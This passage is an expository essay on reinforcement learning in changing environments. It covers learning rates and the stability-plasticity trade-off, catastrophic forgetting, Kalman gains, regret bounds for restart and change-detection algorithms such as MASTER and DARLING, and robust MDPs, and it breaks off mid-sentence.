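# Stability and plasticity in reinforcement learning when goals change and environments are uncertain

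## Stability, plasticity and the learning rate

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. The agent might be a game-playing program, a robot, or a phone app that decides when to send a health reminder. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its later actions to collect more reward. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how people and animals learn.

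Some of the field's best-known results come from settings that hardly change. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, then raced it with learning switched off. This worked partly because the physics and scoring were the same as in training. Health apps, tutoring systems and online marketplaces are harder settings because people's needs and the technology around them change. An agent in these settings has to keep learning, which creates a conflict between stability and plasticity. Stability means keeping useful knowledge and not overreacting to noisy outcomes. Plasticity is the ability to change estimates and behaviour in response to new data.

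### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), rewards, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, nothing earlier is assumed to help predict what comes next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

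The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward to expect from there on:

V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | starting in s]

The Q-value is the same sum with the first action also fixed. Gazi and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. A γ of 0.99 then amounts to looking about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead. Values depend on both rewards and transitions, so a change in either can make a stored value wrong.

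*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) uses the drive home from work to introduce two kinds of agent. A driver who has gone the same way hundreds of times can rely on habit, like a model-free agent, which stores values or a policy learned from experience and does not predict next states. A driver who pictures the road map and works out a route resembles a model-based agent, which uses a model of transitions and rewards to compute values or plans. Planning takes more time and computation than looking up a stored value.

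Model-free agents commonly learn by the temporal-difference method, which corrects one estimate with the help of the next:

V(s) ← V(s) + a[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state that follows s, r is the reward received on the way, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose each minute on the road costs one point and, for simplicity, γ is 1. The stored value of leaving the office is −25. One evening the driver takes 10 minutes to reach the bridge, and the stored value of being at the bridge is −20. The new estimate for the whole trip is therefore −30, so the error is −5. With a = 0.1, the value of leaving the office moves to −25.5 before the driver gets home.

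### One bad result, three causes

Suppose the usual trip scores −25 and one evening it scores −40. The drop may be noise, such as a delay from a lorry stalled at a junction, in which case tomorrow will be normal.

The city may instead have closed the bridge for a year. In that case the transitions have changed, because the road that used to lead across the river now leads to a 15-minute detour.

The goal can also change while the roads stay the same. For example, somebody at home may ask for toilet paper (an errand taken from Kool and colleagues). The drive still takes 25 minutes, but arriving without the toilet paper loses 15 points. The reward function has changed, while the transitions are the same.

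A model-free agent that scores whole trips receives −40 in all three cases. With a = 0.1, it moves its estimate from −25 to −26.5 each time. That change is too large for the stalled lorry and far too small for the closed bridge. The errand poses a more basic problem, because the driver's knowledge of the roads is still good and only the worth of the destinations has changed. According to Kool and colleagues, a model-free learner has to relearn all its stored values through experience after a change, whereas a model-based learner can correct the one part of its model that is wrong and use planning to work out the consequences elsewhere.

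A model-based agent has this advantage only once its model is right. It has to estimate rewards and transition probabilities from noisy experience, and each estimate needs its own learning rate. One slow drive home doesn't justify revising the model, just as it doesn't justify abandoning a habit. The model also adds a second kind of prediction error, which occurs when the agent reaches a state it did not predict. If a bridge is closed, the car ends up somewhere the model did not predict. If the goal has changed, the car goes where the model predicted and only the reward differs from the prediction. An agent that never predicts next states lacks this second error signal.

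### The origin of the dilemma, and catastrophic forgetting

The phrase "stability-plasticity dilemma" comes from the neural-network theorist Stephen Grossberg. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces it to a 1980 paper. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, states the problem more fully, asking how a system can resist fluctuations that don't affect its success yet adapt quickly to environmental demands that do. The goal, in his words, is "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". One of his examples is reaching for a seen object. In adults, the link between eye and hand looks fixed, but it adapts rapidly when they wear inverting prisms.

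Grossberg also argued that a single cell cannot separate meaningful signals from noise using only its own signals, and that one has to look at the system as a whole. The driver with one bad evening has much the same problem. Forgetting can also be helpful. In the later article, Grossberg points out that the settings that guided an infant's arm would be useless in an adult, so it is better for the motor system to lose them.

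Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network is trained on new data. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the classic demonstration, an experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a small network until it had thoroughly learned 17 sums involving the number one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9). Then they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums for the number two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five passes through the new ones and to 1% after ten, and after 15 it got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

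French attributes the collapse to such networks storing everything in one set of weights. This lets them generalise, but it also means that a change made for one sum disturbs the others. Later work found that some networks that failed every old item relearned the material very quickly, which suggests that part of the knowledge had survived. It also found that in domains with a lot of regular structure, training first on a random sample of the domain made the catastrophic interference disappear.

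The stability-plasticity dilemma arises even without shared weights, though shared weights make it worse. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) cite work by Nishanth Anand and Doina Precup on agents that keep a separate table entry for every state. These agents must still overwrite older estimates to track present conditions, and preserving the older estimates makes them less accurate now. Meinert and colleagues also warn that not every drop in performance is forgetting. An agent may still have the old skill but be unable to tell that it applies, which easily happens when the same observation calls for different actions under different goals. Plasticity loss, the opposite failure to forgetting, is a trained network's declining ability to fit new targets.

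### One estimate and one learning rate

The trade-off is easiest to see in a single number. Let V be an estimate of an average reward, and after each reward r apply

V ← V + a(r − V)

This is the temporal-difference rule for a decision that ends after one step. Multiplying out n updates gives

Vₙ = (1 − a)ⁿV₀ + a[rₙ + (1 − a)rₙ₋₁ + (1 − a)²rₙ₋₂ + …]

with the bracket running back to r₁. The estimate is a weighted average in which each reward counts for (1 − a) times as much as the one after it. Statisticians call this an exponentially weighted moving average, and factories have long used it to monitor production.

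Suppose first that nothing changes. The rewards scatter independently around a fixed mean with variance σ². Variances of independent terms add, each multiplied by the square of its weight, so the long-run variance of V is

a²σ²[1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)⁴ + …] = a²σ²/[1 − (1 − a)²] = [a/(2 − a)]σ²

The same derivation appears in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes on quality control. A small a keeps the estimate steady, while an a of 1 makes it equal to the latest reward, including all of its noise.

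If the mean jumps to a new level and stays there, each update removes a fraction a of the expected error, so a fraction (1 − a)ⁿ remains after n updates. A smaller a therefore makes the estimate adapt more slowly.

| Learning rate a | Long-run variance, as a share of σ² | Updates needed to remove 90% of the error after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.005 | about 230 |
| 0.1 | about 0.053 | about 22 |
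| 0.5 | about 0.33 | about 4 |

No value of a makes the estimate both quick to adapt and steady. For a driver who makes one trip per working day, 230 updates take roughly a year, 22 take a month and 4 take less than a week. If ordinary traffic makes the trip vary with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the estimate fluctuates by about 20 seconds at a = 0.01, a little over a minute at 0.1 and almost 3 minutes at 0.5.

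The expression (1 − a)ⁿ is also the share of the old estimate that survives n updates, so the agent loses old values even when they might be useful later. With a = 0.1, a one-month bridge closure erases 90% of what the agent had learned about the old trip. Because the agent stores only one number for the trip, it can't keep the old estimate alongside the new one, and it needs another month to relearn the old one when the bridge reopens.

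An agent can start with a high learning rate and lower it over time. Setting a to 1/n at the nth update makes V the plain average of all rewards so far, which is ideal if the mean never changes. But if the mean jumps after 1,000 rewards, V would need about another 9,000 to move 90% of the way to the new mean, because the agent gradually stops learning as a shrinks.

### The best rate for a drifting mean

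Between no change and a single jump lies steady drift. Let the mean take a random step before each new reward, with variance p times the noise variance σ². If e is the error of the estimate, the noise in a reward enters the next error multiplied by a, the step of the mean enters in full, and (1 − a)e carries over. In the long run the mean squared error settles at

[a/(2 − a) + p/(a(2 − a))]σ²

The left-hand term is the noise variance from before, and it rises with a. The other term is the lag behind the moving mean, and over most of the range it falls as a grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives a² + pa − p = 0, and the positive solution is the best constant rate:

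K = [−p + √(p² + 4p)]/2

The formula gives a rate of about 0.095 at p = 0.01 and about 0.62 at p = 1. For small p, the rate is close to the square root of p, so a hundredfold rise in drift variance raises the rate only about tenfold.

At p = 0.01, the best learning rate leaves a mean squared error of about 0.105σ². A rate of 0.5 leaves 0.35σ² because it responds too strongly to noise, and a rate of 0.01 leaves 0.51σ² because it adapts too slowly. At p = 1, a rate of 0.01 produces an error about 31 times the best achievable.

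K is also what engineers call the steady-state Kalman gain. The Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, and it computes a fresh learning rate at every step. In the notation of Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, the rate is

α = (w + v)/(w + v + s)

where w is the uncertainty left over from earlier observations, v the variance of the drift and s the variance of the noise. After the observation, w becomes (1 − α)(w + v). Writing P for (w + v)/s, the filter settles where K = P/(P + 1) and P = K + p, the two relations given in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025). Substituting one into the other returns K² + pK − p = 0. When the noise and the drift are Gaussian with known variances, no other use of the past rewards has a smaller mean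 squared error.

The filter also handles early learning well. It learns fast while it has little information, then slows to the nonzero rate that the drift requires. With no prior knowledge and p = 0.01, its learning rate starts at 1, drops to 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, and levels off at 0.095. TU Berlin's *Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE* illustrates that the uncertainty converges to the same level whether it starts too high or too low.

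A value function contains many numbers that depend on one another, and the trade-off carries over. For a fixed policy, the values in an MDP solve a set of linear equations, and when the environment changes the solution moves. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) bounds the total tracking error over T steps for this type of problem at any constant learning rate η up to 1:

‖x₁ − x₁*‖²/(ηκ) + ητσ²T/[κ(2 − ηκ)] + W_T/(η²κ²)

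The first term is the error from a bad starting point, the second is accumulated noise, and the third is the lag behind a target whose total movement is W_T. κ and τ are constants of the problem. When both are 1, the noise term is η/(2 − η) times σ² per step, the same as for the single estimate. The lag term has η² in its denominator, which is the right size for a target that keeps moving in one direction, because if the mean shifts by d at every step, the estimate ends up trailing it by d/η. A higher rate still reduces the error from the starting point and from lag, and increases the error from noise.

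Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, suggest that abrupt changes may demand more plasticity than gradual drift. Their agents learn successor features, which are predictions of how much of each feature the agent will encounter. The agents keep these predictions separate from the weights that represent how much each feature is worth.

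### Telling noise from change

All of these formulas assume that p is known, but a deployed agent rarely knows it. When a reward is surprising, the agent should use a lower learning rate if noise produced it and a higher one if the environment has changed.

Researchers who study learning therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the known spread of outcomes in an unchanged environment. If a reward follows an action only 30% of the time, one missing reward carries little information, so the learner should average over a long period at a low learning rate, as *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* explains. Unexpected uncertainty is surprise that suggests the environment has changed. In the model behind *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, where outcome probabilities occasionally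 jump, strong evidence of a jump pushes the learning rate towards 1, whatever it was before, because the old data no longer describe the environment and the learner has to start again. When a jump looks unlikely, the rate keeps falling as data accumulate.

Evidence of a lasting change can build quickly. Suppose that ordinary traffic makes the drive home very slow on 5% of evenings, that on any given day there is a 1% chance of the bridge closing for the long term, and that a closed bridge always makes the drive very slow. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a closure is about 17% after one slow evening, 81% after two in a row and 99% after three. The driver would therefore usually be wrong to replan after one slow evening, but almost certainly right to do so after three.

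Factory control charts use a simpler version of the same logic. In a worked example from *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, the operator keeps a moving average with a = 0.25 and sounds an alarm when the average is more than three of its own standard deviations from the target. The 13th measurement is the most extreme, at 2.6 standard deviations of the raw data, but it does not trigger the alarm. The next three are less extreme but all lie on the same side of the target, and the alarm sounds at the 16th.

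Piray and Daw point out that noise and drift both make outcomes more variable, so a learner that knows neither cannot separate them by the size of its surprises, but it can use the order of the outcomes. Drift makes successive outcomes resemble each other, because a mean that has moved tends to stay near its new position, while noise weakens the resemblance. In their simulations, a learner that estimated both quantities from outcomes alone did so well enough to raise its learning rate under more drift and lower it under more noise. People adjust their learning rates in the same way.

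Estimating only the noise level or only the rate of change can be worse than estimating neither. A learner that treats the noise level as fixed has to attribute any increase in error to change, so it learns faster even when the environment has only become noisier. RMSProp, a common method for training neural networks, makes the opposite mistake, shrinking its steps when recent errors have been large. In a test problem where the best step size can be computed exactly, *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) shows that RMSProp lowered the step size when faster drift called for a larger one, and raised it when it should have come down. IDBD, a method that learned the step size from the data, tracked the best value accurately. Whether large errors call for faster or slower learning depends on whether change or noise caused them, and neither the fixed-noise learner nor RMSProp checks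 the cause.

Evidence on how well agents balance stability and plasticity comes from theorems, controlled experiments, adversarial tests, studies of people and animals, and experience with fine-tuned and deployed systems. Theorems apply to every problem that meets their assumptions, while experiments and field experience show what particular learners did under particular conditions.

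## Theory: regret when rewards and dynamics change

An inaccurate value estimate does no harm until it leads to a worse action. Theorems about changing environments therefore tend to count lost reward instead of estimation error. The usual measure is dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to a policy that is optimal at every moment of a changing problem. For an agent that plays M episodes, each starting in a state s₁, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, define it as

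Regret = Σₘ [Vₘ*(s₁) − Vₘ(s₁)], with m running from 1 to M

Here Vₘ* is the best value achievable under the rewards and transitions of episode m, and Vₘ is the value of the policy the agent used in that episode. An older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the best fixed policy over the whole period. Suppose a bridge closes for half the year. A driver who takes the detour all year may do as well as any fixed route allows, and so have no static regret. That driver still loses 15 minutes a day while the bridge is open.

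No learner can keep up with an environment that changes without limit, so the theorems restrict the amount of change. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) introduced the variation budget, a cap on the total change. In the version that Mao and colleagues use for MDPs, the total change, Δ, is found by adding the largest change in any average reward to the largest change in the transition probabilities between consecutive episodes, then summing across all episodes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a budget of 10 allows ten jumps of a reward from 0 to 1, or a thousand shifts of 0.01.

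The budget adds changes in the goal to changes in the dynamics, but changes in the dynamics can do more harm. Mao and colleagues prove that the optimal Q-values can change by at most Δᵣ + HΔₚ, where Δᵣ is the change in rewards, Δₚ the change in transitions and H the number of steps in an episode. The effect of a changed transition can be up to H times as large because it can leave the agent worse off for the rest of the episode.

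Besbes and colleagues also found that some learner's average loss per step shrinks towards zero if the budget grows more slowly than the number of steps T, but that no learner can achieve this if the budget grows in proportion to T. A Kalman filter tracks a steadily drifting mean, for which the budget usually does grow in proportion to T, and even the best learning rate leaves the filter with a permanent error.

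Another way to limit change is to limit the number of changes. In a piecewise-stationary environment, the rewards and transitions stay fixed except at N unknown moments, when they may jump by any amount. This describes a bridge that closes one day and reopens a year later, but not traffic that gradually worsens.

### Three ways to forget

Algorithms for these settings differ mainly in how they reduce the influence of old data. Some discount it, giving each observation less weight as it ages, which is what a constant learning rate does. Others use a sliding window, which keeps the latest W observations and drops the rest.

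Other approaches restart learning on a fixed schedule, discarding everything the agent has learned. Between restarts, the agent assumes its environment won't change, so it can use any method designed for a fixed environment.

An agent can also run a statistical test on incoming data and restart only when the test indicates a change. This avoids needless restarts, but a false alarm makes the agent discard useful knowledge, and a missed change leaves it following an outdated policy.

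### How often to restart

To find the best restart schedule, we can assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent restarts every L steps. Ignoring constant factors, its estimates are off by about 1/√n after n steps of fresh data, so it loses about √L in reward over each segment. Over T steps there are T/L segments, so the total loss from relearning is about T/√L.

Data also go stale within a segment. If the environment moves by d during a segment, each of the L steps can lose about d, for a loss of Ld. The movements in all the segments add up to at most Δ, so the total cost of drift is about LΔ. Together,

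regret ≈ T/√L + LΔ

Frequent restarts raise the first term and rare restarts raise the second. They are equal when L = (T/Δ)^(2/3), and each is then Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3).

For T = 1,000,000 and Δ = 10, this gives segments of about 2,150 steps and regret on the order of 21,500. The two terms add up to about 43,000, close to the exact minimum of about 41,000. If the agent restarted every 100 steps, relearning alone would add about 100,000 to its regret. In an environment that never changed, the agent would need no restarts, and its regret would be only about √T = 1,000.

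An agent loses much less if it knows when the changes happen. If the environment jumps ten times and the agent restarts exactly at each jump, it goes through 11 segments and loses about √(11T), or 3,300. The gap between 3,300 and 21,500 is the main reason to use change detection.

### Model-based and model-free bounds

*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) presents SWUCRL2-CW, a model-based algorithm that estimates every reward and transition probability, with a margin of error for each, from a sliding window of the last W steps. Among the models that fit within those margins, it picks the one that allows the most reward and follows the best policy for that model. This "optimism" makes the agent explore, because an action it has rarely tried has a wide margin and might be very good.

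When the dynamics drift, an agent can estimate a model that matches no environment that ever existed, as Cheung and colleagues show with an example that has two states and two actions in each. At any time, one action in each state moves the agent to the other state and the other keeps it in place, so the agent can always cross in one step. The actions swap roles every 1,000 steps. An agent that changes policy at unlucky moments can spend almost all of a 4,000-step window taking whichever action currently keeps it in place. From this data, it estimates that every action almost always keeps it in place and that crossing takes about 1,000 steps on average.

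Their remedy is to widen the margins for transition probabilities beyond what the statistics require. This is unusual, since in a fixed environment tighter margins normally mean less regret. With the wider margins, regret grows at most as

D_max(Δᵣ + Δₚ)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4)

up to logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D_max is the largest "diameter" the environment ever has, meaning the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. To set the window and the margins, the designer must know the total budgets Δᵣ and Δₚ, though not when the changes will occur. A companion algorithm, BORL, achieves the same bound without the budgets by trying out different settings in successive blocks and favouring those that earn more.

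RestartQ-UCB, from Mao and colleagues, is model-free and restarts on a schedule. At each restart it sets every Q-value to the largest total reward that could still be collected in the episode. The agent therefore tries each action until experience brings its value down. Its regret grows at most as

S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H T^(2/3)

again up to logarithmic factors. Mao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than the same expression with H^(2/3) in place of H, so little room for improvement remains. The designer must know Δ to set the schedule. Without it, a version called Double-Restart Q-UCB learns how often to restart by trial and error, at the price of an extra term H^(3/4)T^(3/4).

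| Algorithm | Must know the total budget? | Growth with Δ and T | At Δ = 10, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWUCRL2-CW (model-based) | Yes | Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4) | about 56,000 |
| BORL (model-based) | No | Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4) | about 56,000 |
| RestartQ-UCB (model-free) | Yes | Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) | about 21,500 |
| Double-Restart Q-UCB (model-free) | No | Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + T^(3/4) | about 53,000 |

The table leaves out the factors for states, actions, diameter and episode length. It also doesn't show that model-free learning is better in general, because the model-based algorithms handle one endless run and the model-free ones handle separate episodes. When there is only one state, so that transitions don't matter, SWUCRL2-CW also reaches the Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate.

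With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the missing factors multiply RestartQ-UCB's bound of 21,500 by about 74, to 1.6 million. Even an agent that earned no reward would have regret of at most 1 million, so the bound is uninformative at that horizon. It becomes informative at about 4 million steps, or later once constants and logarithms are included.

### MASTER: detection without prior knowledge

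In 2021 Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo published MASTER, which wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm to adapt it to changing environments and is designed to need neither the budget nor the number of changes. According to *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024), MASTER's stated guarantee is that, in most of the settings Wei and Luo considered, regret grows no faster than the smaller of √((N + 1)T) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, up to logarithmic factors. These rates are the best possible in N, Δ and T, even for an algorithm that receives N and Δ in advance.

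MASTER divides time into blocks and schedules copies of the base algorithm of many different lengths within each block. One copy spans the whole block, and random draws decide when the shorter ones start. The shortest copy scheduled at any moment chooses the actions. Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, and MASTER restarts if either of two tests based on these estimates detects a change. The first test checks whether a copy has earned clearly more than the lowest estimate so far in the block, a sign that the environment has improved. The second checks whether rewards have fallen well short of the estimates, a sign that it has become worse.

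The tests require discrepancies larger than any that can occur unless the number of steps, T, is very large. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so neither discrepancy can exceed 1. At T = 1,000,000, the alarm thresholds are at least 15.6 for the test for improvement and 5.2 for the test for decline, so neither alarm can go off, whatever happens in the environment. They prove that both thresholds can be reached only if T is at least 1.24 billion. In the simplest case, a choice between two actions with no states, T must be at least 143 billion.

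Until then, MASTER restarts more or less at random. Its regret bound also exceeds T, and so guarantees nothing, up to about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. In simulations of piecewise-stationary problems with a single state, methods built on standard change-detection tests consistently earned more reward than MASTER.

Two years later, in *DARLING*, the same researchers (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) reported an error in the proof itself. The proof calculates the chance that a short copy starts at a particular time, given that the block is still running. But a block ends when an alarm sounds, and alarms depend on which copies ran. They argue that the proof therefore should not have used the original probability for the random draws that schedule the copies, or treated those draws as independent. In the main text they write that, to their knowledge, the error can't be fixed, but in an appendix they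 say only that they doubt there is an easy fix. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, a follow-up paper by Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), states without qualification that the error invalidates the published proof.

The proof may be easier to repair than this objection suggests. Whether a block is still running at time t depends only on tests before t, and the draw for a copy due to start at t is independent of those tests. Taking the draws in order of time might therefore recover the original probability. A repair would still have to handle another part of the same condition, which involves the estimate in use at time t, because that estimate can depend on the draw. Even with a repaired proof, the bound will give no information about runs of practical length.

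### DARLING: probing for changes

DARLING, the same group's alternative, also wraps around an ordinary learner, but it checks directly for changes in the rewards and transitions. This requires data that a good learner doesn't collect. A driver who has settled on the detour has no reason to drive to the closed bridge, so never finds out it has reopened.

DARLING gets the data from probing episodes. At regular intervals, it sets the learner aside for one episode and chooses all actions at random. It uses the results only to detect changes. For every combination of state, action and step, it keeps a history of the rewards received and, for each possible next state, a history of ones and zeros recording whether the agent ended up there. A change in the goal shows up in the reward histories, and a change in the dynamics shows up in the transition histories. When DARLING detects either kind of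 change, it erases the histories and everything the learner had learned.

In their experiments, the researchers tested each history with a generalised likelihood ratio. The test splits the history at every possible point and asks how much better two averages, one before the split and one after, explain the data than a single average does. Gerogiannis and colleagues give the score for a split of n observations after the kth as

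k·kl(μ₁, μ) + (n − k)·kl(μ₂, μ)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages before and after, μ is the overall average, and kl measures how far apart two probabilities are. An alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold that rises slowly with n. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 20% of the time, and then 80% of the time. At the threshold from the DARLING experiments, 20 observations on each side of the change score 7.7 against a threshold of 10.9, so there is no alarm. With 30 on each side, the score is just above the threshold of 11.6. Smaller changes take longer to find, since halving the size of a shift roughly quadruples the data required.

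DARLING's guarantee assumes that random actions reach every state at every step with some minimum probability, and that the changes are far enough apart to collect data for the tests before and after each one. Under these conditions, regret grows no faster than √(SAH³NT), up to logarithmic factors, with T now counting episodes. The designer doesn't need to know how many changes there will be.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case. They construct a problem in which the agent walks down a branching tree, and at the end one action has a slightly better than even chance of leading to reward. After a change, an even better action may appear wherever the algorithm is expected to look least. What the agent learned earlier doesn't help it find this action, so it has to search the whole tree again. In practice, old knowledge is rarely this useless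 after a change, and an agent that could reuse it might do much better than the bound suggests.

In experiments on ten benchmark problems, each lasting 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more than every competitor in all the piecewise-stationary tests, including ones with an average of 659 changes. Almost all of these tests violated the theorem's assumptions. It is less clear that detecting changes explains this success. The experiments used the probing rate from the theorem's formula, which for a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps gives one probing episode in about 5,200, or roughly ten in the whole run. Even a history that switched from all zeros to all ones would need 14 observations to trigger a detection. Larger problems get more probing episodes, but also have more histories to fill. Some of DARLING's advantage may therefore come from the learner inside it, which was among the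 strongest available for fixed environments.

### Keeping part of what the agent learned

Restarting from scratch gives up all stability for plasticity. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) tried three less drastic ways to restart RestartQ-UCB.

A partial restart raises each Q-value only by the most that the optimal value could have changed, instead of resetting it to the maximum. If an action was worth 2 out of a possible 10 and values could have changed by at most 3, the agent restarts it at 5. An action that was nearly worthless then needs much less retesting. To use this version, the agent must know the budgets for rewards and transitions.

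With adaptive restarts, the agent decides when to restart by forecasting its reward instead of following a schedule. It records its total reward in a window of episodes during initial learning, in its best window, and in the current window. It restarts if learning again for one window and then returning to its best performance would yield more reward than continuing. Suppose the three totals are 30, 100 and 60. With ten windows left, continuing would yield 600 and restarting 930, so the agent restarts. With one window left, continuing would yield 60 and restarting only 30, so it continues. To make this comparison, the agent must know how much time remains. And because it tracks only its own reward, it will miss a new and better option as long as the reward from the old one stays the same. DARLING's probing addresses this problem.

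Selective restarts adjust only the Q-values along the path that led to a surprising result. Of the three, this comes closest to correcting only what is wrong.

Nonaka and colleagues report that, compared with RestartQ-UCB, their methods cut dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated problems and by 91% in a "combination lock", where reaching the reward takes a long sequence of correct actions. Two test environments are limited evidence, but the large gains suggest that complete forgetting, although nearly optimal in the worst case, wastes a lot of useful knowledge in more ordinary cases.

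### The cost of working out the consequences

Regret bounds cover lost reward but not computing time. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) instead study how long an algorithm takes to update the value of the starting state after the MDP changes. They assume the algorithm has full access to the MDP and is told exactly what has changed.

A change can be as small as moving some probability from one possible next state to another, for one action in one state. Papadimitriou and Peng prove that even then, in the worst case, the computation time per change, averaged over a long series of changes, grows almost in proportion to S × A × H. For a problem with a million states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that product is a billion. Approximate answers take this long too, even when the task is only to tell a value of at least H/4 from one of at most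 H/100.

The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. Roughly, it holds that for the hardest logic puzzles of a certain type, no method is much faster than trying every combination. If it is true, then given n sets of type B and n of type C, finding out whether any C lies entirely inside a B takes close to n² steps. Papadimitriou and Peng build an MDP in which each action chooses a B. The agent then lands on a random element of that set and collects a reward if the element also belongs to the current C. The starting state has a high value only if some B contains the current C. Moving on to the next C takes a few small changes to the MDP, so an algorithm that updated the value with little computation each time would solve the set problem faster than is possible if the conjecture is true.

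Adding a new action takes much less computation. The time per change depends on H and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states. A new action can only raise values, so the algorithm can wait until a value has risen noticeably before passing the increase back to earlier states, and no value can rise noticeably very often. In the drive home example, opening a new bridge is easy to handle, but closing an old one is hard because every route that relied on it may now be worse than some alternative the driver had ruled out.

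These results limit model-based agents as well as model-free ones. Kool and colleagues argued in favour of planning that a model needs correcting only where it is wrong. Papadimitriou and Peng agree that the correction is trivial, since changing two entries in a table takes constant time, but working out the consequences is slow even with a perfect model. A model still reduces the experience an agent needs, but in the worst case the agent must do nearly as much computing as it would to solve the problem from scratch. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that a practical agent might explore further after each change, and restart once that stops helping.

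It is unclear how far these results apply to deep networks. The regret bounds for tabular methods grow with the number of states, and modern applications have so many states that the bounds become meaningless. The hardness theorem doesn't cover systems that approximate values with a shared set of weights, though the paper that proves it conjectures a similar result for them. Sharing weights could make updating easier, through generalisation, or harder, through the interference that causes catastrophic forgetting. Worst-case theorems also cover problems designed so that a small change is as disruptive as possible. If most real changes affect only a few decisions, or affect many in a regular way, a network might need far less work to adapt than it would in the worst case.

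## Theory: policies that hedge and policies that infer what changed

An agent that restarts or revises its values must gather new experience after every change. It can get by with less if it prepares in advance for several environments it might face. It can hedge, by choosing a policy that does acceptably in all of them, or infer, by using recent experience to work out which environment it is in. Neither approach requires the agent to change its stored values after training.

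Suppose an agent takes one action in each of ten episodes, and at the start worlds A and B are equally likely. The safe action always gives a reward of 5. Left gives 10 in world A and 0 in world B, and right gives 0 in A and 10 in B. A hedging agent takes the safe action every time and gets a total reward of 50.

An inferring agent guesses left or right in the first episode, for an expected payoff of 5. The result shows which world it is in, so if the world is fixed, the agent earns 10 in each of the other nine episodes, for an expected total of 95. If the world switches with probability 0.1 before each new episode, the best choice is still the action that would have been correct in the previous episode. That action earns an average of 9 per episode, so the expected total is 5 + 9 × 9 = 86. With a switching probability of q, the total is 95 − 90q, which is more than the hedge earns when q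 is below one half.

An adversary can defeat this strategy by switching the world after every episode. An agent that follows the last result then chooses wrongly in every episode after the first, and if its first guess is also wrong, it earns nothing. The hedging agent still earns 50. No policy can guarantee more, because the adversary could instead toss a coin to choose the world before each episode, and then every action would earn 5 on average.

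### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP replaces the single table of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every table the designer considers plausible. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

where π is the policy and P the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the worst transitions in the set. The set can also cover possible goals, by including several reward functions, and this version is somewhat easier to solve.

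Designers often build the set from data by putting a margin of error around each observed frequency. Suppose the drive home over the bridge takes 20 minutes in light traffic and 40 in heavy traffic, while a detour always takes 28. Traffic was heavy on 20% of the trips the driver has recorded, but the trips are so few that the true chance could plausibly be anything from 10% to 50%. At 20%, the bridge takes 24 minutes on average and is the better route. At 50%, it takes 30, so a robust driver takes the detour.

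The guarantee depends on the set containing the true transitions. If there is a 95% chance that it does, the policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving its calculated worst-case return.

Ordinary planning solves the Bellman equation, which defines the best value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it. The robust version adds a minimum. In the form given by *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), it is

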